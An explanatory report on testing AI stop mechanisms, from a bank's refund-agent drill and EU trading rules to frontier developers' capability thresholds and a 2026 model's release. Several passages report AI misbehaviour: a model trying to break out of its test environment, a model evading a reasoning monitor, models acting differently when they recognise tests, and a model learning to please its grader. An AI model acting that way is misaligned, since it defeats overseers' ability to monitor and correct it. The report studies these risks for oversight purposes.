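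The longest delay came from the duty manager, who had just left for the day and didn't read the alert until 7:15 p.m. The software should have paused the agent after 15 minutes without a reply, but it counted the phone's automatic delivery receipt as a reply. The manager then spent more than two hours looking for the cause before ordering a stop, much as Knight's staff did. A tabletop exercise would not have revealed the receipt problem, because everyone would have said the pause worked.

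The same response would have been too slow for a worse fault. At a 60% error rate, the auditors would have recorded nine errors in 27 minutes, but the other delays would have been the same. The fault would have run for just over five hours at $10,000 an hour and cost about $50,500. If the bank fixes the receipt problem, the automatic pause would limit the loss to about $7,000.

The drill also didn't test the software the bank relies on at night, which tracks the share of refunds approved. The planted errors went only into the auditors' queue. The bank could test the software by feeding it a copy of an evening's data with extra approvals added.

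### How much can a few drills prove?

Suppose the bank runs ten drills and stops the agent in time in all of them. That is less reassuring than it sounds. If the true failure rate were 26%, the bank would still have about a 5% chance of ten successes in a row. At 95% confidence, a run of *n* successes with no failures therefore allows a failure rate of up to:

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n)

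After ten drills without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 26%, and after 30 it is about 10%. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, the bank would need 299 successes in a row, which would take about 25 years of monthly drills. One failure in ten drills raises the upper bound to about 39%.

Even these figures are reliable only if the drills resemble real incidents and the arrangement stays the same. Ten drills on Tuesday mornings are weak evidence of how well the arrangement would work on a Sunday night. If the bank fixes something after each drill, the earlier results come from an arrangement it no longer uses.

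The bank should therefore run most of its repeat tests where they take little effort. It can test the payment caps automatically every night on a copy of the software, and would have 299 results in about ten months. It can also add five wrong cases to the auditors' queue each day, which would take them about 25 minutes, and leave those cases out of the count that sets off the trigger. In the drill, the auditors caught nine of 14 errors, which is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 35% to 87%. If they caught 100 of 150 planted errors over a month, the range would narrow to about 59% to 74%.

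Estimating a trigger's false alarm rate also takes a long record. If a new trigger does not fire during 30 normal days, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as one every ten days.

Full drills are too rare to measure reliability well, but they are good at finding defects. A single drill exposed the problem with the delivery receipt, and the bank doesn't need a precise estimate of reliability to know that it should fix it.

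### What trading firms have to test

Some of the most detailed legal duties to test a stop mechanism apply to firms that trade by algorithm, whether or not the algorithm uses AI. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires these firms to have a *kill functionality*, the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. They must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, which lets them cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest. Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, so firms also need a plan for managing the positions they still hold.

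Every year, a firm must test whether its systems and controls, including the kill function, can withstand stress. The tests must use twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. The firm must also test its business continuity plans, which include a policy on using the kill function and arrangements for shutting down an algorithm without disrupting the market. The risk function writes a report on the year's checks, the internal audit team examines it if the firm has one, and senior management approves it.

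Firms must also test periodically whether people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours. The test takes a few phone calls, and it might have revealed that the refund bank's alert was going unread.

European Commission rules require software to handle some responses automatically. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. If an algorithm repeats a strategy more than a preset number of times, the system must disable itself until a designated person turns it back on. Such a limit could have stopped Knight's system early.

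The regulation does not require unannounced drills or limit how long people can take to decide. Its stress tests must not affect the live system, so a firm can test the kill function on a copy. Keeping tests off the live system is sensible because a failed test could harm other traders. But testing a copy with eight correctly updated servers would not have revealed the one server that Knight's technician failed to update.

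The rule about doubled volumes would be useful for testing the refund agent's fallback. If requests rose from 10,000 to 20,000 a day, the simple rules might settle 12,000, but the staff could still handle only 1,500. The queue would then reach its safe maximum of 3,000 in about 11 hours instead of 29. A fallback that passes a test in a quiet week may therefore fail when a widespread card problem leads many customers to ask for refunds at once.

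Firms also have to decide when an old test result is no longer valid. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets authority, suggests that firms consider new tests after they change thresholds, kill-switch logic or alert triggers, replace a data feed, or retrain a machine learning component. Like the PRA, ESMA warns about small adjustments that add up. For the refund agent, raising the trigger from nine errors to ten might call for a replay, and a new payment system would call for another stop drill.

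ESMA says that when an outside supplier runs a trading firm's algorithms, the firm should be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent or help. A bank could test this with a drill in which nobody may call the supplier.

Detailed rules have not led to consistent testing. The UK kept the regulation after leaving the EU, and more than seven years after the rules took effect, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined compliance at a sample of firms that trade with their own money. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that most of the ten firms understood their obligations well, but that compliance varied significantly and testing and deployment had shortcomings. Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* lists inconsistent testing records and unclear ownership of trade controls among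 the weaknesses.

The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that the regulator used attestations (formal statements from a firm) to make sure two firms made progress. The review covered ten firms, which is too few to describe the whole industry. Still, it weakens the case that more specific rules on AI triggers would be enough by themselves, because a supervisor would also have to check the test records.

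### What is known about AI in practice?

Banks, AI developers and operators of driverless cars publish very little about their stop drills. Most public evidence on how financial firms test AI comes from supervisors' programmes and from surveys.

The UK's main programme is AI Live Testing, in which the FCA and a technical partner, Advai, help firms that are ready to use AI in UK markets. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of about five to ten firms each and began working with the first in October 2025. According to the FCA, that group consisted of Gain Credit, Homeprotect, NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. The firms' questions included how to evaluate AI systems and monitor them once they are live.

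QA Financial's *Barclays, UBS and Lloyds join FCA's live AI testing push in UK* (2026) reports that a second group, which includes those three banks, started in April 2026 and will continue until the end of the year. The FCA's evaluation is due in the first quarter of 2027. It should provide evidence about monitoring under real conditions, which laboratory tests often miss. But the participants applied to join, and they get expert help, so they are probably better prepared than the average firm. The evaluation would be more useful to other firms if it included how long participants took to detect and stop faults.

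The programme has already contributed to guidance, which the FCA published on 19 October 2026. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws its examples of good practice and areas for improvement from AI Live Testing, other experiments with firms and the FCA's supervisory work. According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), an article by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the guidance focuses on treatment of consumers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. A parliamentary committee had asked for practical guidance by the end of 2026 because firms found it hard to apply general rules to new uses of AI.

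The FCA still does not plan to write AI-specific rules, but the lawyers expect closer scrutiny. They advise firms to compare their own uses of AI with the examples and to be ready with evidence that they meet the FCA's expectations. A record of drills, including times and failures, would be stronger evidence than a written procedure for stopping a system.

#### A survey that changed in the retelling

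In April 2026, Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) asked 230 US banking professionals in which area of AI incident response their institution was least prepared. Of the respondents, 37.83% chose regulatory reporting of AI failures and 34.35% chose kill-switch protocols. The remaining 28% chose either putting things right for customers or preparing for adversarial attacks.

Together the top two answers account for 72% of respondents. Each respondent chose only one area, so the answers show which area is a bank's weakest but not how weak it is. A bank with a well-rehearsed kill switch might still choose it if the other three areas were stronger, and a bank with no kill switch might choose regulatory reporting because that was even worse. The answers therefore don't show how many banks lack a kill switch, and the true share could be above or below 34%.

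Later accounts lost this distinction. In a May press release, Wolters Kluwer (2026) stated that 34.35% of respondents said kill-switch protocols "aren't in place", although respondents had not been asked that. In June, American Banker covered the survey under the headline *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026), which turned the ranking into a claim about what banks lack.

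The survey also counts individuals rather than banks, and several respondents may work for the same bank. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance products to banks, so it benefits if they believe they are unprepared. Still, respondents could have chosen other weaknesses, so the result is some evidence that many bankers feel unsure about stopping a model. Asking each bank when it last stopped a live AI system in a drill, and how long that took, would be more informative.

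### Why tests overstate readiness

Staff who know about a drill prepare for it. If the refund bank had announced the Thursday drill, the duty manager would probably have stayed at her desk, and the bank would have measured a decision time of minutes instead of nearly four hours. Unannounced drills give a more accurate figure, but they inconvenience customers. The stop in the example delayed about 1,040 requests while the fallback started. Four such drills a year would delay about 4,200, or roughly 0.1% of the year's requests.

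Frequent drills can also lead staff to assume that a real alarm is another test. The bank can counter this by requiring them to treat every alert as real until the observer tells them otherwise. For payment screening, where even a short stop does more harm, the bank could first run the drill on a small share of the traffic.

Familiar faults cause a similar problem. Suppose engineers adjust the monitors until they catch 19 of 20 known faults. If the monitors then catch only 12 of 20 new ones, the bank's real detection rate is closer to 60% than to 95%. To avoid this, people outside the team can design the faults, drawing on incidents at other firms, and keep some of them secret. This takes skilled people away from other work, and the supply of secret faults runs down because engineers will adjust the monitors to catch each one they see.

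Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. A tester in a hurry might add a zero to a refund, while the agent's own mistakes tend to come with a plausible explanation. The bank can instead plant real errors that its auditors missed and complaints later revealed. An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so planted cases should look like ordinary work.

The head of refunds would like a good result to show the board, and so may make a drill easy or repeat a failed one until it succeeds. Internal audit should therefore choose the timing and record every attempt. The board has to accept that this makes the reports look worse, because a bank that reports several years of perfect drills has probably been setting itself easy ones.

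Cost limits how often a bank can do all this. Suppose a full drill costs $15,000 in staff time and disruption. Finding the problem with the delivery receipt would save about $43,500 the next time the 60% fault occurred, or about $21,750 a year if the fault occurred once every two years. One full drill a year would pay for itself if it found a defect of that size, but monthly drills would cost $180,000 a year and would justify that cost only if they kept finding new defects. The bank could instead hold a full drill once or twice a year and after major changes, and use nightly software tests, planted audit cases and out-of-hours phone checks in between.

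## How do AI developers set limits for harms that have never occurred?

The bank can count the refund agent's errors and work out a limit from their cost. AI developers can't do this for the harms that worry them most, such as a terrorist group using a model to make a biological weapon, or a model escaping human control and causing a disaster. Models have left their test environments, but nothing on that scale has happened, so developers have no error rate to measure.

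A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose people have used powerful language models for four years without one. By the formula for drills without a failure, that record is consistent with a chance of catastrophe of up to 53% a year. Showing that the chance is below 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, and the models would have to stay the same throughout.

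A single event could also exceed any tolerance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. If a developer budgeted for $1 billion of harm a year, a 1-in-300 annual chance of a $300 billion catastrophe would fit the budget, because the expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the catastrophe would use up 300 years of that budget, and most of the victims would never have agreed to the risk.

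Developers therefore base their limits on what a model can do, which they can test before anybody is hurt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds among the elements that twelve developers' policies share. Like the bank's trigger on late payments, these thresholds are meant to prompt action before a loss occurs. But the bank derived its trigger from a risk tolerance, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written triggers without stating what probability of catastrophe they would accept.

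### Three companies' thresholds

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's framework and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A *safety case* is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025, with a rewrite announced in August 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
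| What the company measures | Help with known or new chemical and biological weapons, opportunities for sabotage, automated research | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement abilities, each at a High and a Critical level | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment |
| What crossing a threshold requires | The company's own planned safeguards, with stronger ones recommended for the whole industry | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | Safeguards and a safety case |
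| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| Is a pause required? | Only in two scenarios that depend on competitors | Yes, at Critical, until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | Broad release has to wait for approval of the safety case |

Developers define most of these thresholds in words. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without people. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more numerical. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than about five times the cost,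 or if AI seems to have doubled the pace of progress. If the resources behind AI normally grow ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means they grow 81-fold in a year.

The companies disagree about which dangers need thresholds. OpenAI has a threshold for cyberattacks, while Anthropic has no separate threshold for them. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025 because it did not meet its new criteria for severe harm. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model could therefore cross a threshold at one company and not at another, even if both companies got the same test results.

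Anthropic's policy lists the safeguards it plans to adopt itself separately from the much stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry. For new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of requests. It recommends that the industry also make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would gain little from using or stealing the model, but it does not promise to meet that recommendation alone.

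Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. The first is when it has a very capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly capable model can show that its risks are contained. Neither promise applies if a close competitor has weak safeguards, which may well be the most likely situation. Anthropic would then "strongly consider" a pause but would not have to make one.

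OpenAI's wording is stricter. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. However, OpenAI writes that standard, so it decides when the halt ends. OpenAI's framework also allows the company to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided it acknowledges the change publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and stays more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. If several companies adopted it, their safeguards could all fall to just above those of the least careful developer.

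The companies make the final decisions themselves. At Google DeepMind, an internal body must approve a safety case before any broad release, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve risk reports. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some directors, must also approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that competitors create the risk anyway.

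### From test result to release

In 2026, OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity applied to a real model, GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training. Early triggers should work this way, prompting developers to act before they are sure a model has reached a dangerous level of capability.

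OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but may have seen some of the answers. In one task, it failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead used a different one it recalled from memory. OpenAI then built a test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

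Next, OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. They then asked it to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

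The outside evidence was more mixed. The testing company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and one browser and one operating system are arguably not many, so OpenAI could have concluded that Astra fell short. It chose the more cautious reading, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the model Critical.

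It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule about halting development. It had paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back some larger runs for longer, but continued smaller-scale work. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical. Whether this counts as a halt depends on when Astra became Critical and when OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, both of which OpenAI decided.

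The new safeguards were substantial. In a cybersecurity test, Astra refused 91.5% of *jailbreaks* (requests written to get around a model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its task in 56% of runs, while Astra never tried to break in. OpenAI also limited advanced functions to vetted users and added a monitor that can stop an agent. Four outside teams found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

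OpenAI put this evidence in an internal report. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Astra went on general release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it doesn't specify how low the chance of a successful jailbreak has to be. If each jailbreak has an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tries ten has a 59% chance that at least one gets through. The real chance should be much lower, because the refusal test left out OpenAI's other safeguards.

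One of those safeguards is also getting weaker. The new monitor reads the model's written reasoning, and Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found Astra less likely to break safety rules overall, so there may be less for the monitor to catch. But as models improve, a developer's model may cross a higher threshold just as the developer's ways of checking it become less reliable.

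### When the tests give no clear answer

The cybersecurity evidence was unusually direct because Astra could attack real software in a laboratory. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people start a pandemic, so developers use substitute tests. In one of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level in biology, the model predicts how well certain bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. OpenAI set the warning level at a score of 0.75 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. A version of Astra without the usual refusals scored 0.45.

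Astra scored well below the warning level of 0.75 on one test, but there is no evidence that a model becomes dangerous at that level. Another test, on viruses that can carry genes into cells, had a warning level of 0.600, and Astra scored 0.528. Tests can also have flaws that nobody notices at first. OpenAI retired one after it found that some versions of the model had used the words "single_true" in a label to guess how many answers were right.

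When the evidence is unclear, someone has to decide whether to treat a model as having crossed a threshold. Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5.1 model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, but held that judgement "with some uncertainty". It released a related model, Claude Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as before. OpenAI had treated uncertainty about Astra's hacking ability as a reason to add safeguards. The evidence differed, so both decisions may have been right. But a threshold gives much more protection if the developer has to show that a model is below it than if someone else has to show that the model is above it.

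In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research now required more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. If some of the required precautions take little effort, it makes sense to take them before it is certain that a model has reached the threshold.

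### What the EU's code requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms to the public. Developers can show that they are doing so by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed.

The code leaves each developer to decide how much risk is acceptable. The developer must define its own risk levels, justify them, and decide whether the risks from its model are acceptable before going ahead. The levels must be measurable and based on capabilities, though developers can add estimates of risk. At least one level must be higher than any the model has reached, so that there is always another trigger ahead. Developers must also leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected.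 All developers must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must not continue with development, release or use until it has made the risk acceptable. It might have to restrict or withdraw a model that is already on the market. This is stricter than Anthropic's policy, in which most pauses are optional. Anthropic covers legal duties beyond its policy in separate documents, so the policy alone does not show what it must do in Europe. OpenAI also published a separate document for this purpose in May (OpenAI, 2026).

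The code's weakness is that a developer could comply while defining "acceptable" risk generously. The Commission can question the justification, but without a common standard it would have trouble showing that a carefully argued risk level was wrong.

### Should developers state a probability?

Nuclear power and aviation can also cause intolerable accidents, and their regulators do use probabilities. The US nuclear regulator's benchmark is less than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Aircraft makers have to show that they expect failures that would destroy an aircraft less than about once in a billion flight hours.

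*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers the same approach for AI. A *risk threshold* might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage. This is more principled than a capability threshold, because capabilities matter only for the harm they could lead to. Two models may be equally capable in virology, but one that anyone can download is more dangerous than one that runs only in a guarded laboratory. A stated probability also lets the public compare the risk with others it already accepts or rejects.

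*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains how a developer could turn such a tolerance into triggers. The developer would pair each risk indicator, such as a score on a test of weapons knowledge, with a *control indicator*, such as the share of attacks that its safeguards stop. When the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator has to reach a matching level for the developer to stay within its tolerance.

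A simple version of the calculation is:

share of attempts that may get through = tolerance ÷ (attempts per year × chance of success without safeguards)

Suppose a developer will tolerate a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophic attack each year. Analysts expect 20 groups a year to try, and think an unprotected model would give each group a 1% chance of success. The safeguards must then stop 99.95% of attempts, or all but one in 2,000.

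One objection is that the inputs are guesses. If the number of groups could be anywhere from two to 200, and the chance of success anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the safeguards would have to stop between 95% and 99.9995% of attempts. A developer could pick inputs that justify its existing safeguards, and the result would still look scientific.

Nuclear engineers can compare their estimates with an operating record. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five cores, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. That rate is worse than the US benchmark, but not thousands of times worse. AI developers release new models every few months and have no such record. They also face attackers who look for weaknesses in the safeguards.

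Koessler and colleagues accept much of this objection. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. This seems right for now, but the uncertainty remains even when the numbers are left out. A developer that calls its safeguards sufficient has still made assumptions about how many people will attack and how often they will succeed, and nobody outside can examine those assumptions. A published range, even one as wide as 95% to 99.9995%, would show which assumption matters most.

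Koessler and colleagues also think that regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer's board has a much weaker claim to decide what chance of a pandemic is acceptable for everyone else than a bank's board has to decide how much of its shareholders' money to risk on restaurants.

### Who may move the limit?

AI developers write their own thresholds, judge whether a model has crossed them, and can rewrite them, whereas a bank's head of lending can't raise the loss limit on her own loans. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be in its safeguards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, considers the latest version an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal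 judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

Anthropic's policy has changed the most visibly. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that promise with the two scenarios that depend on competitors. Anthropic has published nine versions in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026.

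Anthropic had good reasons for some of the changes. Its first policy required full tests every three months, which led to rushed work and one round that finished three days late, so it extended the interval to six months. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because they could miss new dangers or trigger safeguards too early. A developer that never revised its thresholds would still be judging models in 2026 by guesses it made in 2023.

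Other changes are harder to judge. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model, from the threats that one of its security standards had to cover. Eight days later it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said that the main danger came from users getting around safeguards, and that theft by the few capable employees added little risk. That may be true, but the argument is less convincing because the change came so soon before the standard was first applied.

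In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research again. Under the revised version, if AI greatly sped up research but a chip shortage held overall progress steady, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because it expects the steady trend to continue. But the shortage could end quickly, and the trigger would then fire only after progress had accelerated.

The most important argument is for dropping the promise to pause. Anthropic reasons that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. This problem is real, but every developer can make the same argument about the others, and Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy.

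OpenAI's experience suggests that developers face the most pressure to revise a limit when it starts to matter. By then, a company has a finished product waiting and knows which wording would allow its release. When OpenAI published its 2025 framework, it expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way, 11 days after OpenAI had said it could not rule out that level for Astra.

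Developers sometimes hold back when no rule clearly requires it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's August slowdown went further than many critics would have predicted, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented it as keeping a promise to act if capabilities outpaced safety. That week Anthropic, which had usually been more cautious than OpenAI, announced that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a set of third-party notes, records that Anthropic had earlier withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, although its policy did not require this. Because these decisions were voluntary, they are weak evidence of what the companies would do if they had more to lose by holding back.

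Two rules would make revisions easier to trust. A developer could apply a looser threshold only to models it has not yet begun to train. It could also require an outside body's approval to loosen a threshold, but not to tighten one. Anthropic already does some of this. Its board must approve changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes each version with its reasons. But it must get an outside review of a risk report only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a very capable model and leaves out important information.

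### A common limit for all developers

In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest internal models. According to Axios, these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. In response, OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

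A company can use a model to write code, run experiments and help train its successor without releasing it to the public. A threshold that applies only at release would not restrict these uses. OpenAI's Critical level does cover development. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier ones, but the model may have been in use for weeks by then.

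The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed on 30 November that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring this with *perplexity*, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

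Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage and notes the probability, *p*, that it gave to each word that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a model that predicts the text better has a lower perplexity. Measuring it takes little compute, and every developer could use the same text. Nobody would have to argue about whether two systems count as "many". A common limit would also address Anthropic's reason for not pausing alone, as long as each company could verify that the others were keeping to it.

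On 4 December, Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply by co-founder Jared Kaplan. Kaplan gives Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offers to collaborate, but argues that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects it to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

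The objections are strong. When Astra broke into the browser, it had software tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, and it worked for 41 hours. None of that changes how well the underlying model predicts the next word. Simply making a model report less confidence could be enough to game the measure. If the model halved the probability it gave to each correct word, its perplexity would double, but it could still rank the words in the same order and be just as useful. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at tasks without improving its predictions, and Anthropic found a model learning to please its grader during this kind of training.

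Perplexity might still be useful as an early indicator. A sudden improvement could require a developer to run the slower tests for weapons, hacking and sabotage before continuing training. Developers would then have less reason to game the score, because a good score would not be enough to approve a model. But whatever measure they choose, they would still have to agree on what makes safeguards "adequate", which requires deciding how large a chance of catastrophe is acceptable.
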